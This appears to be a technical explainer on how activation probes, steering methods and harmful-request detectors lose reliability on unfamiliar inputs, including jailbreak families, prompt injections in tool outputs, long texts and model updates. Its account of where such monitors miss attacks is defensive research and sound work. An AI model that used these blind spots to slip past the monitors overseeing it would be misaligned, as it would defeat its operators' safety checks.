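# How activation probes, steering and activation-based detectors behave on inputs unlike their training data

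## Probes, steering and what counts as an unfamiliar input

Activation probes and activation steering are ways to monitor and control large language models using their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. Steering changes the numbers while the model runs, for instance to make it refuse more often or write less toxic text. Both require little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Probes are already used in products, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini.

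Developers fit both tools on a limited set of examples, often a few hundred or a few thousand. Users then supply inputs that may differ from those examples in topic, language, length or purpose, and some users write theirs to avoid detection.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and further calculations transform the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector that a given layer produces for a given token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat,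 which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations in this model.

Because of attention, the same word has different activations in different sentences. The activations for "bad" in "not too bad, actually" may not resemble those for "bad" in a complaint. The choice of layer also matters for a probe, because early layers tend to carry grammar and local meaning, while later layers tend to carry more abstract content.

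Probes and steering rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that many features people can name, such as sentiment or refusal, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. Braun considers the strong version, that nearly all features are directions, almost certainly false for these models, but finds ample evidence that some are. A sparse autoencoder is a network built on the same idea. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates an activation x as a constant vector c plus a weighted sum of these directions, x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one activation. A probe can then use the strengths as input instead of the raw activation.

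### Probes

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image classifiers, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique in 2023 to whether a statement given to a language model is true, according to the short history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

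s = w·x + b

The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so that s = 2 becomes 0.88 and s = −1 becomes 0.27. Training adjusts w and b to bring the output near 1 on examples with the property and near 0 on those without it. The formula gives a score for every possible vector, including vectors unlike any in the training set, and the score alone does not show whether a vector is one of these.

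An operator needs a threshold to turn a probe's score into an alarm. Operators usually score a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 1%, score above it. The probe and its threshold together form a monitor.

A probe must produce one score for a prompt with many tokens, so it also needs a rule for combining information across tokens, called pooling. The simplest rule uses only the last token, whose activation can draw on everything before it. Other probes average the scores of all tokens or take the maximum. An attention probe takes a weighted average, using a learned function of the activations to set the weights. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues also compute attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and use the highest as the score.

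The choice between taking the mean and the maximum of the token scores determines how a probe responds to length. Suppose 10 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score +5 and the other 990 score −1. The mean is −0.94, well below a threshold of zero, while the maximum is +5. But with the maximum, a single spurious token can trigger an alarm, and a longer text has more tokens that might do so.

### Steering vectors and steering maps

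The most common steering method starts from pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest. In one of Braun's datasets, the prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy ends with the short-sighted answer and the other with the patient one. Braun records the activation at the answer token in both copies, subtracts the patient copy's activation from the short-sighted copy's, and averages the differences over 250 such pairs to get a steering vector v. During generation, the method adds λv to each activation, where λ sets the strength.

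Adding a fixed vector pushes every token the same way, whether or not the token carries the concept, as Makarov (2026) points out in *One Vector or Many?*. A steering map replaces the fixed push with a fitted function, so the change depends on the activation. Linear-AcT shifts and rescales each coordinate separately. MiMiC applies an affine function a → Wa + b that gives the steered activations the same mean and covariance as the target examples. A third kind of map, which Makarov examines, groups the training activations into clusters, computes a displacement for each cluster and moves a new activation along a mixture of these displacements, weighted towards the nearest clusters.

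The maps all aim to move activations from the distribution that lacks a concept to the one that has it, while disturbing unrelated information as little as possible, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it. Braun notes that a simple function may approximate the right change badly, while a flexible one may fit limited training data and then fail on other inputs. A map has to extrapolate the change itself to a new input, whereas a fixed vector stays the same and only the model's response to it can vary. A fitted map does not always differ much from a vector, though. When Makarov tested a clustered map at its default settings for reducing toxicity, it was statistically equivalent to adding the difference of means at every layer in all eight comparisons.

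### AUROC and the errors of an alarm

Researchers most often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In the notation of Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, where S⁺ and S⁻ are the two scores,

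AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The formula doesn't include a threshold, but an alarm has one, and therefore has two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that don't set it off.

In a hypothetical test, a monitor scores 100 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones. Ninety-five of the harmless prompts score 0.1, and the other five, perhaps questions from security students, score 0.9. All ten harmful prompts score 0.6. A harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one in 95% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold must be 0.9 or above, and the monitor misses every harmful prompt. At a tolerance of 5%, it would catch them all.

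Real monitors behave this way too. Gao trained a probe to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. That is a small sample, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a jump in detection almost as abrupt as the one in the invented example. A detector with an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks caught 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

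### Ways an input can be unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the tool's training examples or was made in a different way. A distribution shift is the same kind of difference between whole datasets. *DeepLens* (2023) summarises the distinction statisticians draw between covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, and concept shift, where the relation between input and label changes, as when a company decides that requests it used to allow now count as misuse. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) also distinguishes background shift, a change in features such as genre that carry no information about the label, from semantic shift, a change in the features that do.

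The simplest kind of unfamiliar input comes from a new topic or dataset, even one that looks similar to the training data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one collection of mathematics problems reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on another. Researchers usually measure this with a leave-one-dataset-out test, training on all their datasets but one and testing on the one left out. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) applied this test to probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Correct and incorrect answers became harder to separate on the dataset left out, and the separation largely disappeared when the training data came from a different task. Probes trained on each dataset separately still did well, so the information was present in the activations, but its relation to the label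 had changed. In terms of activations, this is a concept shift, even if the labelling rules stayed the same.

Style and language can change while the request stays the same. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. When the harmless prompts came from an unrelated source, the AUROC in Amharic was 0.977. When their wording resembled that of the harmful prompts, it was 0.561, though in French it stayed at 0.993. In the first comparison, the probes could have relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not the property of interest. Prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless English prompts with an AUROC of 0.688 when the harmless prompts came from the unrelated source, and 0.534 when they had similar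 wording. A test on unfamiliar inputs can therefore overstate a probe's performance if a shortcut still predicts the label in those inputs.

Length alone can make an input unlike the training data, because pooling combines activations from more tokens and attention mixes information from more text. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

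The target behaviour may also take a new form. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth failed even on negated statements. "Paris is not in France" has an ordinary topic and style, but it is false in a new way, through negation.

Finally, someone may write the text to evade detection. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve families of published jailbreaks, unchanged, including nonsense-like suffixes found by automated search, translation into Zulu, persuasive paraphrase and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. An attacker who can query the detector and adjust the text to its responses poses a harder problem. These categories of unfamiliar input overlap, since the Zulu translations are also a change of language.

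### Unusual text, distant activations and changed models

How unusual a text looks and how far its activations lie from the training activations are separate questions. A common measure of how unusual a text looks is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to the text's tokens. More surprising text has higher perplexity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity and checked it on models with public training data, where it closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that data.

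Text unlike the training data does not always cause errors. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* reports on fine-tuned text classifiers, which are not probes but face the same problem. For a classifier trained on film reviews, perplexity distinguished business reviews from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.987, yet accuracy was 94.4% on business reviews and 93.8% on film reviews. For a classifier of logical entailment, perplexity distinguished a new dataset from the training data about as well, with an AUROC of 0.946, but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on the new dataset.

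Unfamiliar text can also produce familiar activations, depending on the layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which a probe identified the language of a prompt 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. Activations differed much less between languages in the middle layers, though some difference remained. Text in a language absent from a probe's training set might therefore produce activations that are far from those in the training set at layer 1 but fairly close to them at layer 11.

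Ordinary text can also produce unusual activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that in several models, the first token of any text, and often the first full stop or line break, has a few extremely large values in its activation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that activations at such tokens are hundreds or even thousands of times as large as at other tokens. A probe trained only on last tokens and then run on every token would receive these outliers in every prompt. Makarov excludes the first position and tokens with extremely large activations from the data used to fit steering maps.

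Tehabsim and colleagues found that a perplexity filter and a linear probe can catch very different attacks. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on Llama 2, the filter caught every prompt in one family of suffix attacks, while the probe caught 0.2%. On average across all twelve attack families, many of them written in fluent prose, the probe caught 70.5% of prompts and the filter 25.2%.

Changing the model also alters the activations, even when the prompts stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes and then updated the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases; fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54%. Even when AUROC is stable, the false positive rate can change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone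 Updates*, saw one monitor's false positive rate rise from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update, while no AUROC in their main comparison moved by more than 0.0058. An update that adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked, but it can push harmless prompts over the threshold.

When operators replace a model, they can run stored prompts through the new one and compare the scores before and after. *Relative Representations* and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) do this to test whether a probe works on a second model. Operators can't check unfamiliar inputs this way because they have no stored sample of prompts that users haven't written yet.

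### Two questions

Does a probe or steering method still work on inputs unlike its training data, and if not, can an operator tell? Work that bears on the first question includes the theory of how such tools extrapolate, tests on left-out datasets, experiments that change one property of a prompt at a time, trials of steering on new prompts, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a system) and audits of alarm thresholds on real traffic.

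The second question concerns a tool's reliable region, the set of activations on which someone has shown that it meets a stated error rate. One direct way to study this region is to test whether distance from the training activations, or some other warning sign, predicts the tool's mistakes. A check based on such a sign can pass an input on which the tool fails or reject one that the tool handles correctly, so the rates of both errors need to be measured.

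## What the training examples determine and what they leave open

A linear probe has one weight for every number in an activation, so it often has far more weights than training examples. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 500 activations of 4,096 numbers each, then collects 1,000 new activations as a test. If none of these 1,500 vectors is a weighted sum of the others, then however the test activations are labeled, even at random, some choice of weights fits both the training labels and the test labels, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. Fitting the training labels therefore doesn't determine how a probe treats new inputs, which also depends on how the training procedure chooses among the weights that fit and on how the new activations differ from the old ones.

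### Directions missing from the training set

A common way to choose is a ridge penalty, which favours small weights. Training then minimises

Σᵢ loss(w·xᵢ + b, yᵢ) + μ‖w‖²

where xᵢ is a training activation, yᵢ is its label, ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and μ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Any weight vector splits into a weighted sum of the training activations and a remainder u perpendicular to all of them:

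w = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + u

Let u be the component of the probe's weights orthogonal to every training activation xᵢ. Since u·xᵢ = 0 for every example, u doesn't affect the training scores or the loss, but it adds μ‖u‖² to the penalty. The loss plus the penalty is therefore smallest when u = 0, so the trained probe's weights are a linear combination of its training activations.

The 500 activations in the example span at most 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the probe gives zero weight to the other 3,596 or more. If a new kind of harmful request differs from a harmless one only in those dimensions, the probe scores both the same.

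A feature with the same value in every training example also gets zero weight if the constant b carries no penalty, as is usual. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero, so the coefficients β sum to zero. The weights are then a combination of the differences between each activation and the training mean, and these differences are zero for a constant feature. If all the training prompts are in English, a direction that only separates English from Amharic has no effect on the score. A change of language can still affect the probe through directions that vary in the training set.

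Without a penalty, the result depends on where training starts. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes w in small steps. Each step is a weighted sum of the training activations, so it cannot change the weight on a direction perpendicular to all of them. That weight keeps its starting value. If it starts at a random value rather than zero, new activations that vary in this direction add noise to the score.

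Long training slowly makes the leftover weights less important. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when logistic regression is trained without a penalty on examples that a linear boundary can separate, the direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier from any starting point. This classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The weights grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the leftover part stays the same size, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves its relative size. The proof does not cover Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales each coordinate of a step separately.

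Real training activations usually vary at least slightly in most directions, but a probe trained without a penalty on its weights can give a large weight to a feature that barely varies and matches the labels only by chance. For example, across 100 examples labelled +1 or −1, a feature might take only the values +0.01 and −0.01, be uncorrelated with the other features, and happen to match the label's sign in 55 examples. With squared-error loss, its weight is the sum of value times label, divided by the sum of squared values plus the penalty μ. That is 0.1/0.01 = 10 with no penalty and 0.1/1.01 ≈ 0.1 with μ = 1. If the feature takes the value 1 on a new kind of input, it adds 10 to the unpenalised score and only 0.1 to the penalised one.

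Even when the training set contains the directions a probe needs, the labels may not identify them. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested this with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. A probe trained on the original data but restricted to 8 to 15 of these components nearly matched a probe trained on the new data. However, the search for these components used labels from the new data.

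### A shortcut in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, one for harm and one for style. Every harmful training prompt has the activation (1, 3) and every harmless one has (−1, −3), perhaps because the harmful prompts came from a forum full of slang and the harmless ones from textbooks. The maximum-margin classifier uses the shortest w that gives harmful examples a score of at least 1 and harmless ones at most −1. By symmetry b = 0, so the condition is w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is parallel to (1, 3):

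w = (0.1, 0.3)

The probe gives style three times the weight of harm because the classes differ three times as much in style. It scores its training examples +1 and −1. A harmful request in textbook style, (1, −3), scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and a harmless question full of slang, (−1, 3), scores +0.8.

If every test input has its style reversed in this way, every harmful input scores below every harmless one and the AUROC is 0. More generally, let a share q of the harmful inputs and of the harmless inputs have reversed style. A harmful input then scores below a harmless one only if both are reversed, so

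AUROC = 1 − q²

The AUROC falls below 0.5 once q exceeds about 0.71. A probe can therefore score below chance even when it detects a feature very well, if that feature's relation to the label has flipped. Researchers have measured below-chance AUROCs for some truth and deception probes on new tasks. At q = 0.5, where style does not predict harm, the AUROC is still 0.75, but a threshold of zero misses half of the harmful inputs and flags half of the harmless ones.

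Weights of (1, 0) would have classified all of these inputs correctly. They equal 0.1 × (1, 3) + 0.3 × (3, −1), but every training example is perpendicular to (3, −1), so the learned weights have no component along it. Adding one harmful example at (1, −3) and one harmless example at (−1, 3) makes the training examples vary along (3, −1), and the maximum-margin weights become exactly (1, 0).

A ridge penalty suppresses chance associations, but it can also weaken this remedy by limiting how much a rare counterexample changes the probe's weights. With 99 ordinary pairs, one reversed pair and squared-error loss, μ = 2 gives weights of about (0.80, 0.06), and the harmful request in textbook style scores +0.61. With μ = 20, the weights are about (0.33, 0.22) and the request scores −0.31, so it is still misclassified.

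A probe can learn to use style as a shortcut even if styles are balanced across the labels in its training data. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a case in which one coordinate holds the true feature and another holds the sum of the true feature and a spurious one. Let harm be ±1 and style ±0.5, independently, with activations of the form (harm, harm + style). The first coordinate is enough to separate the classes, but the maximum-margin weights are (0.8, 0.4), because using the second coordinate widens the margin. A harmful input with a style value of −4, far outside the training range, has the activation (1, −3) and scores −0.4, so the probe classifies it as harmless.

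### Confidence far from the data

A probe's score measures how far an activation is from the decision boundary, not how far it is from the training examples. In the first two-feature example, (1, 3) scores 1, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 73%. The activation (10, 30), ten times further from the origin, scores 10, a probability of 99.995%. The activation (10, −30) scores −8, so the probe gives a strongly harmful input a 0.03% probability of being harmful. But (30, −10), which is also far from the training data, scores 0 and gets a probability of 50% because it lies on the boundary.

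How fast scores grow depends on the direction in which activations move. A random displacement in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, and typically changes the score by only 1/64 as much as a displacement of the same length along w. But real shifts are not random, and a change of topic or style may move activations mostly in directions the probe uses.

Adding hidden layers to a probe doesn't necessarily make it more reliable on inputs far from its training data. Many such probes use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and applies a different affine function, Vx + c, in each. Once an input is scaled up far enough, it stays in one region, where the differences between the class scores normally grow in proportion to its length. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the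 training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up. Dividing all the scores by a constant only means that the input must be scaled up further to reach the same confidence, and rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't catch these inputs.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Normalising activations to a fixed length before probing them also prevents extreme scores caused by their size, though an activation can still point in an unfamiliar direction. Without normalisation, the enormous activations at first tokens and line breaks could produce very large scores in ordinary text. The result also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues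 proved that radial basis function networks, which add up terms that shrink with distance from each training example, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

### Pooling over long texts

Length can cause errors even if every token resembles the training data. In the earlier pooling example, harmful tokens scored +5 and all others −1. With k harmful tokens among n, the mean score is

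(5k − (n − k))/n = 6k/n − 1

which is above zero only if more than a sixth of the tokens are harmful. A harmful passage of ten tokens sets off the alarm in a text of 50 tokens but not in one of 100, although the passage itself hasn't changed.

With the maximum, false alarms are the problem. If each harmless token causes one with probability p, independently of the others, then a harmless text of n tokens sets off the alarm with probability

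1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.0001, or one token in 10,000.

| Tokens in the text | Harmful tokens needed to raise the mean above zero | False positive rate with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 167 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 16,667 | 99.995% |

Suppose a detector flags a text whenever it flags any of the text's n tokens, and it wrongly flags each harmless token with probability p. If these errors were independent, p would have to be about one in ten million to keep the false positive rate at 1% for texts of 100,000 tokens. Errors in real texts are not independent, since a chemistry lecture may contain many suspicious words and a recipe none. The false positive rate for whole texts can therefore be anywhere from p, if the tokens always err together, up to np (or 1, if np is larger than 1). Tests on short texts don't show where in this range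 the rate for long texts will fall.

When a probe scores a text by its highest average over any ten-token window, a ten-token harmful passage fills a whole window, so the score doesn't fall as the text gets longer. A false alarm requires at least two spurious +5 tokens in the same window. If spurious tokens occur independently, this happens in about 0.9% of texts of 100,000 tokens. The rate is higher if they cluster, as in the chemistry lecture.

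On long inputs, attention probes can miss harmful text or raise false alarms. Suppose each of ten harmful tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they receive 60% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 1.5% in one of 100,000. If harmless tokens sometimes get large weights too, false alarms can increase with length. Kramár and colleagues observed too many alarms on long inputs.

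Pooling can also expose a probe to token positions absent from its training set. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to last-token activations, then scored every token and took the maximum score. This gave a lower AUROC than scoring the last token alone in all six combinations of concept and model, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. The experiment did not test directions fitted to all positions, which might have done better. The best pooling rule also depends on the task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in text, while a maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content.

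### A bound on error after a shift

Learning theory offers a general limit on how much worse a classifier can do on new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source distribution S, which supplies the training data, and a target distribution T, on which someone uses the classifier. For every classifier h in a chosen class H, such as all linear probes, they proved that

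error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + J

Two classifiers may disagree on a different share of source inputs than of target inputs. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair of classifiers. The joint error J is the lowest error_S + error_T that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves J. On the target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on at most error_S(h) + error_S(h*) of the source data, and their rate of disagreement on the target data is at most ½d higher. Adding the error of h* on the target data gives the bound.

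In the two-feature example with every style reversed, the shortcut probe has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The probe with weights (1, 0) makes no errors on either distribution, so J = 0. These two probes agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so ½d = 1. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which equals the shortcut probe's target error.

An operator can, in principle, estimate the divergence d without labels by testing how well classifiers distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Estimating J requires correct labels for the target data because J includes errors on those data. Suppose a company keeps receiving the same mix of requests but changes its policy on 20% of them. The activations have the same distribution, so d = 0, but no classifier can follow both policies on the changed requests, so J is at least 0.2. If the policy had stayed the same,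 J could have been 0 and the unlabelled data would have been identical, so no calculation from those data alone can distinguish the two cases.

The bound is also too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee for a typical probe. The finite-sample version adds a term for estimating the divergence. For linear probes on 4,096-dimensional activations, with 10,000 unlabelled activations from each distribution, that term is about 11, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 260 million activations from each distribution. A large divergence also does not imply a large error, because the bound allows for the worst pair of classifiers in H. The film-review classifier described earlier was just as accurate on business reviews, though the two kinds of text were easy to tell apart.

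### The same steering vector at different activations

A first-order expansion shows why the response to a fixed steering vector varies between inputs. Let g(a) be some measure of the model's output, such as the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing), as a function of the activation a at the steered layer. For a small strength λ,

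g(a + λv) ≈ g(a) + λ∇g(a)·v

The gradient ∇g(a) lists how quickly g changes with each number in a. Because the later layers are not linear, the gradient differs between activations, and so does the effect of v. For example, let g(a) = a₁a₂ and v = (1, 0). With λ = 1, steering raises g by 2 at the activation (1, 2) and lowers it by 1 at (1, −1). Products like this occur in attention, which multiplies vectors by weights that, like the vectors, depend on the activations.

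Normalisation also makes a steering vector's effect depend on the input. Before each attention step, many models divide an activation by its size. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) shows that the steering vector then contributes a fixed direction through each attention head, multiplied by coefficients that depend on the input. For example, a vector of length 5 added at right angles to an activation of length 10 makes up about 45% of the length of the normalised result, but only about 5% if the activation has length 100.

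If the output depended linearly on the activation, steering would have a constant effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives this for an idealised model in which steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of a concept at every activation. Even then, the change in probability varies. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 1% only to 7%. Steering also changes the score of a linear probe at the steered layer by a constant amount, and *RAPTOR* (2026) uses this to calculate the strength needed to reach a chosen score. Reaching that score doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, which depends on the later layers.

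*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error from using one vector for all inputs. The method starts from a fine-tuned version of the model, calculates the direction in which slight fine-tuning would move each training activation, and averages these directions into one vector. The mean squared difference between the individual directions and their average is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two training activations and Q is the fastest rate at which the direction changes from one activation to another. This bound covers only the training activations. By the same reasoning, the right direction for a new activation can differ from the average by up to Q times the new activation's average distance from the training activations, provided that the direction changes no faster than Q in the space between them.

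A small part of a steering vector may cause much of the unwanted variation. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used second derivatives to find the directions in which small changes to a steering vector affect the output most. The part of the vector along these directions made up 1–5% of its squared length. In all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, steering with that part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of prompts. Azizi and colleagues attribute this to gradients that vary erratically between inputs. That could explain rates near 50%, but not the 100% rates, where the effect was consistently wrong.

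The first-order formula may also be inaccurate at the steering strengths people use, because the gradient can change over such large steps. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a steering vector scaled to the size of the model's natural activation change had almost no effect, while the conventional, much larger vector changed the answer in both models tested.

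Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that when steering applies to every token and its strength grows without limit, normalisation removes the influence of the original activations, so the output depends only on the steering vector v and not on the prompt. At moderate strengths, in a simplified model, the probability of most words related to the target concept rises and then falls as strength increases, and the peak comes at a different strength for each context. A strength that suits the training prompts may therefore be too weak or too strong for a new prompt.

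### Affine maps away from the training mean

A steering map that applies a fitted affine function can also get the change itself wrong. Suppose the ideal steered activation is Wa + b and the fitted map gives Ŵa + b̂. If ā is the mean training activation and e₀ is the map's error there, the error at any other activation is

e₀ + (Ŵ − W)(a − ā)

The contribution of the estimation error Ŵ − W doubles when an activation is twice as far from the mean in the same direction. A fixed vector avoids this error because it requires no matrix estimate, but it leaves out any part of the ideal change that depends on the activation.

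For a map fitted by linear regression, standard statistics gives the expected size of this error. With a single input x, the standard error of the fitted value is

σ√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where σ is the spread of the data around the line. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* illustrates the formula with skin cancer deaths and latitude in 49 US states, whose average latitude is 39.5 degrees. The 95% confidence interval for the mean number of deaths per 10 million people is 11 wide at 40 degrees and 29.9 wide at 28 degrees.

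The lecture notes for the University of Michigan's *STATS 413* give the corresponding formula for many dimensions, which measures distance from the mean relative to the spread of the training data in each direction. With 100 training activations, the map's prediction has a standard error of about σ, the standard deviation of the noise, at a new activation 10 units from the mean in a direction where the training data have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is the same at an activation only 1 unit from the mean in a direction where that standard deviation is 0.1. A map can therefore be unreliable at activations that are close to the training data by ordinary distance.

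The formula assumes that the true relation is linear, and Penn State restricts its use to the range of the training data. Outside that range, curvature can cause much larger errors than sampling does. If the true output is x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line is flat at 1/3. Its error is 0.67 at x = 1 and 8.67 at x = 3, and more examples from the same range would not reduce these errors.

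Clustered maps like the one Makarov tested can't produce unlimited displacements, because they take a weighted average of the clusters' displacements, which never exceeds the largest of them. That average may still be the wrong change for an activation unlike any of the clusters.

### Quantities that only measurement can supply

These derivations show how errors can arise, but the size of the errors depends on real models and users. The two-feature example does not show how often actual requests contain harm without its usual style, or the style without harm. Using the pooling formulas requires knowing the rate of spurious tokens and how strongly they cluster, and using the steering expansion requires gradients at prompts that nobody has written yet. Even the sign of an effect can be uncertain, as with attention probes on long texts. Researchers can estimate some of these quantities by leaving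 whole datasets out of training, though the results apply only to the kinds of shift those datasets contain.

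## Harmful-request detectors tested on datasets left out of training

With K datasets D₁, …, D_K, a leave-one-dataset-out test trains K probes and computes, for each i,

resultᵢ = metric(probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, measured on Dᵢ)

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the prompts from all datasets together, splits them into parts, usually five, then trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts.

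This inflates a probe's score when most datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, as is common for harmful-request detectors. Collections of attacks seldom include ordinary prompts, so developers take their harmless examples from elsewhere. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, web pages or other text for a model to obey. For testing, Fomin merged one small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless.

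A detector could score each prompt solely by the share of malicious prompts in the dataset it comes from. With Fomin's dataset sizes, this detector would have an AUROC of about 0.97, even though it could not tell malicious prompts from harmless ones within any dataset. Recognising the dataset raises a probe's cross-validation score but does not help on a dataset the probe has never seen.

### The loss on new datasets

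Fomin trained logistic regression probes on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. Their AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets, so the share of pairs in which a harmless request scored above a harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUROC also fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen3.5-2B. Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, which may make these results slightly optimistic.

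The averages hide large differences between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probes caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. They raised false alarms on 0.4% of the harmless instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in Enron. A good result on one model also did not guarantee a good result on another. InjecAgent contains attacks that hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The probe caught 98.9% of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen3.5-2B.

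Leaving out a dataset also changes what a probe can learn from the rest. Without Enron, most of the emails in the training set come from collections of email attacks, so a probe could learn that emails tend to be malicious. A probe trained on all the datasets would have Enron as a counterexample. The test can also be too easy if a similar dataset stays in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

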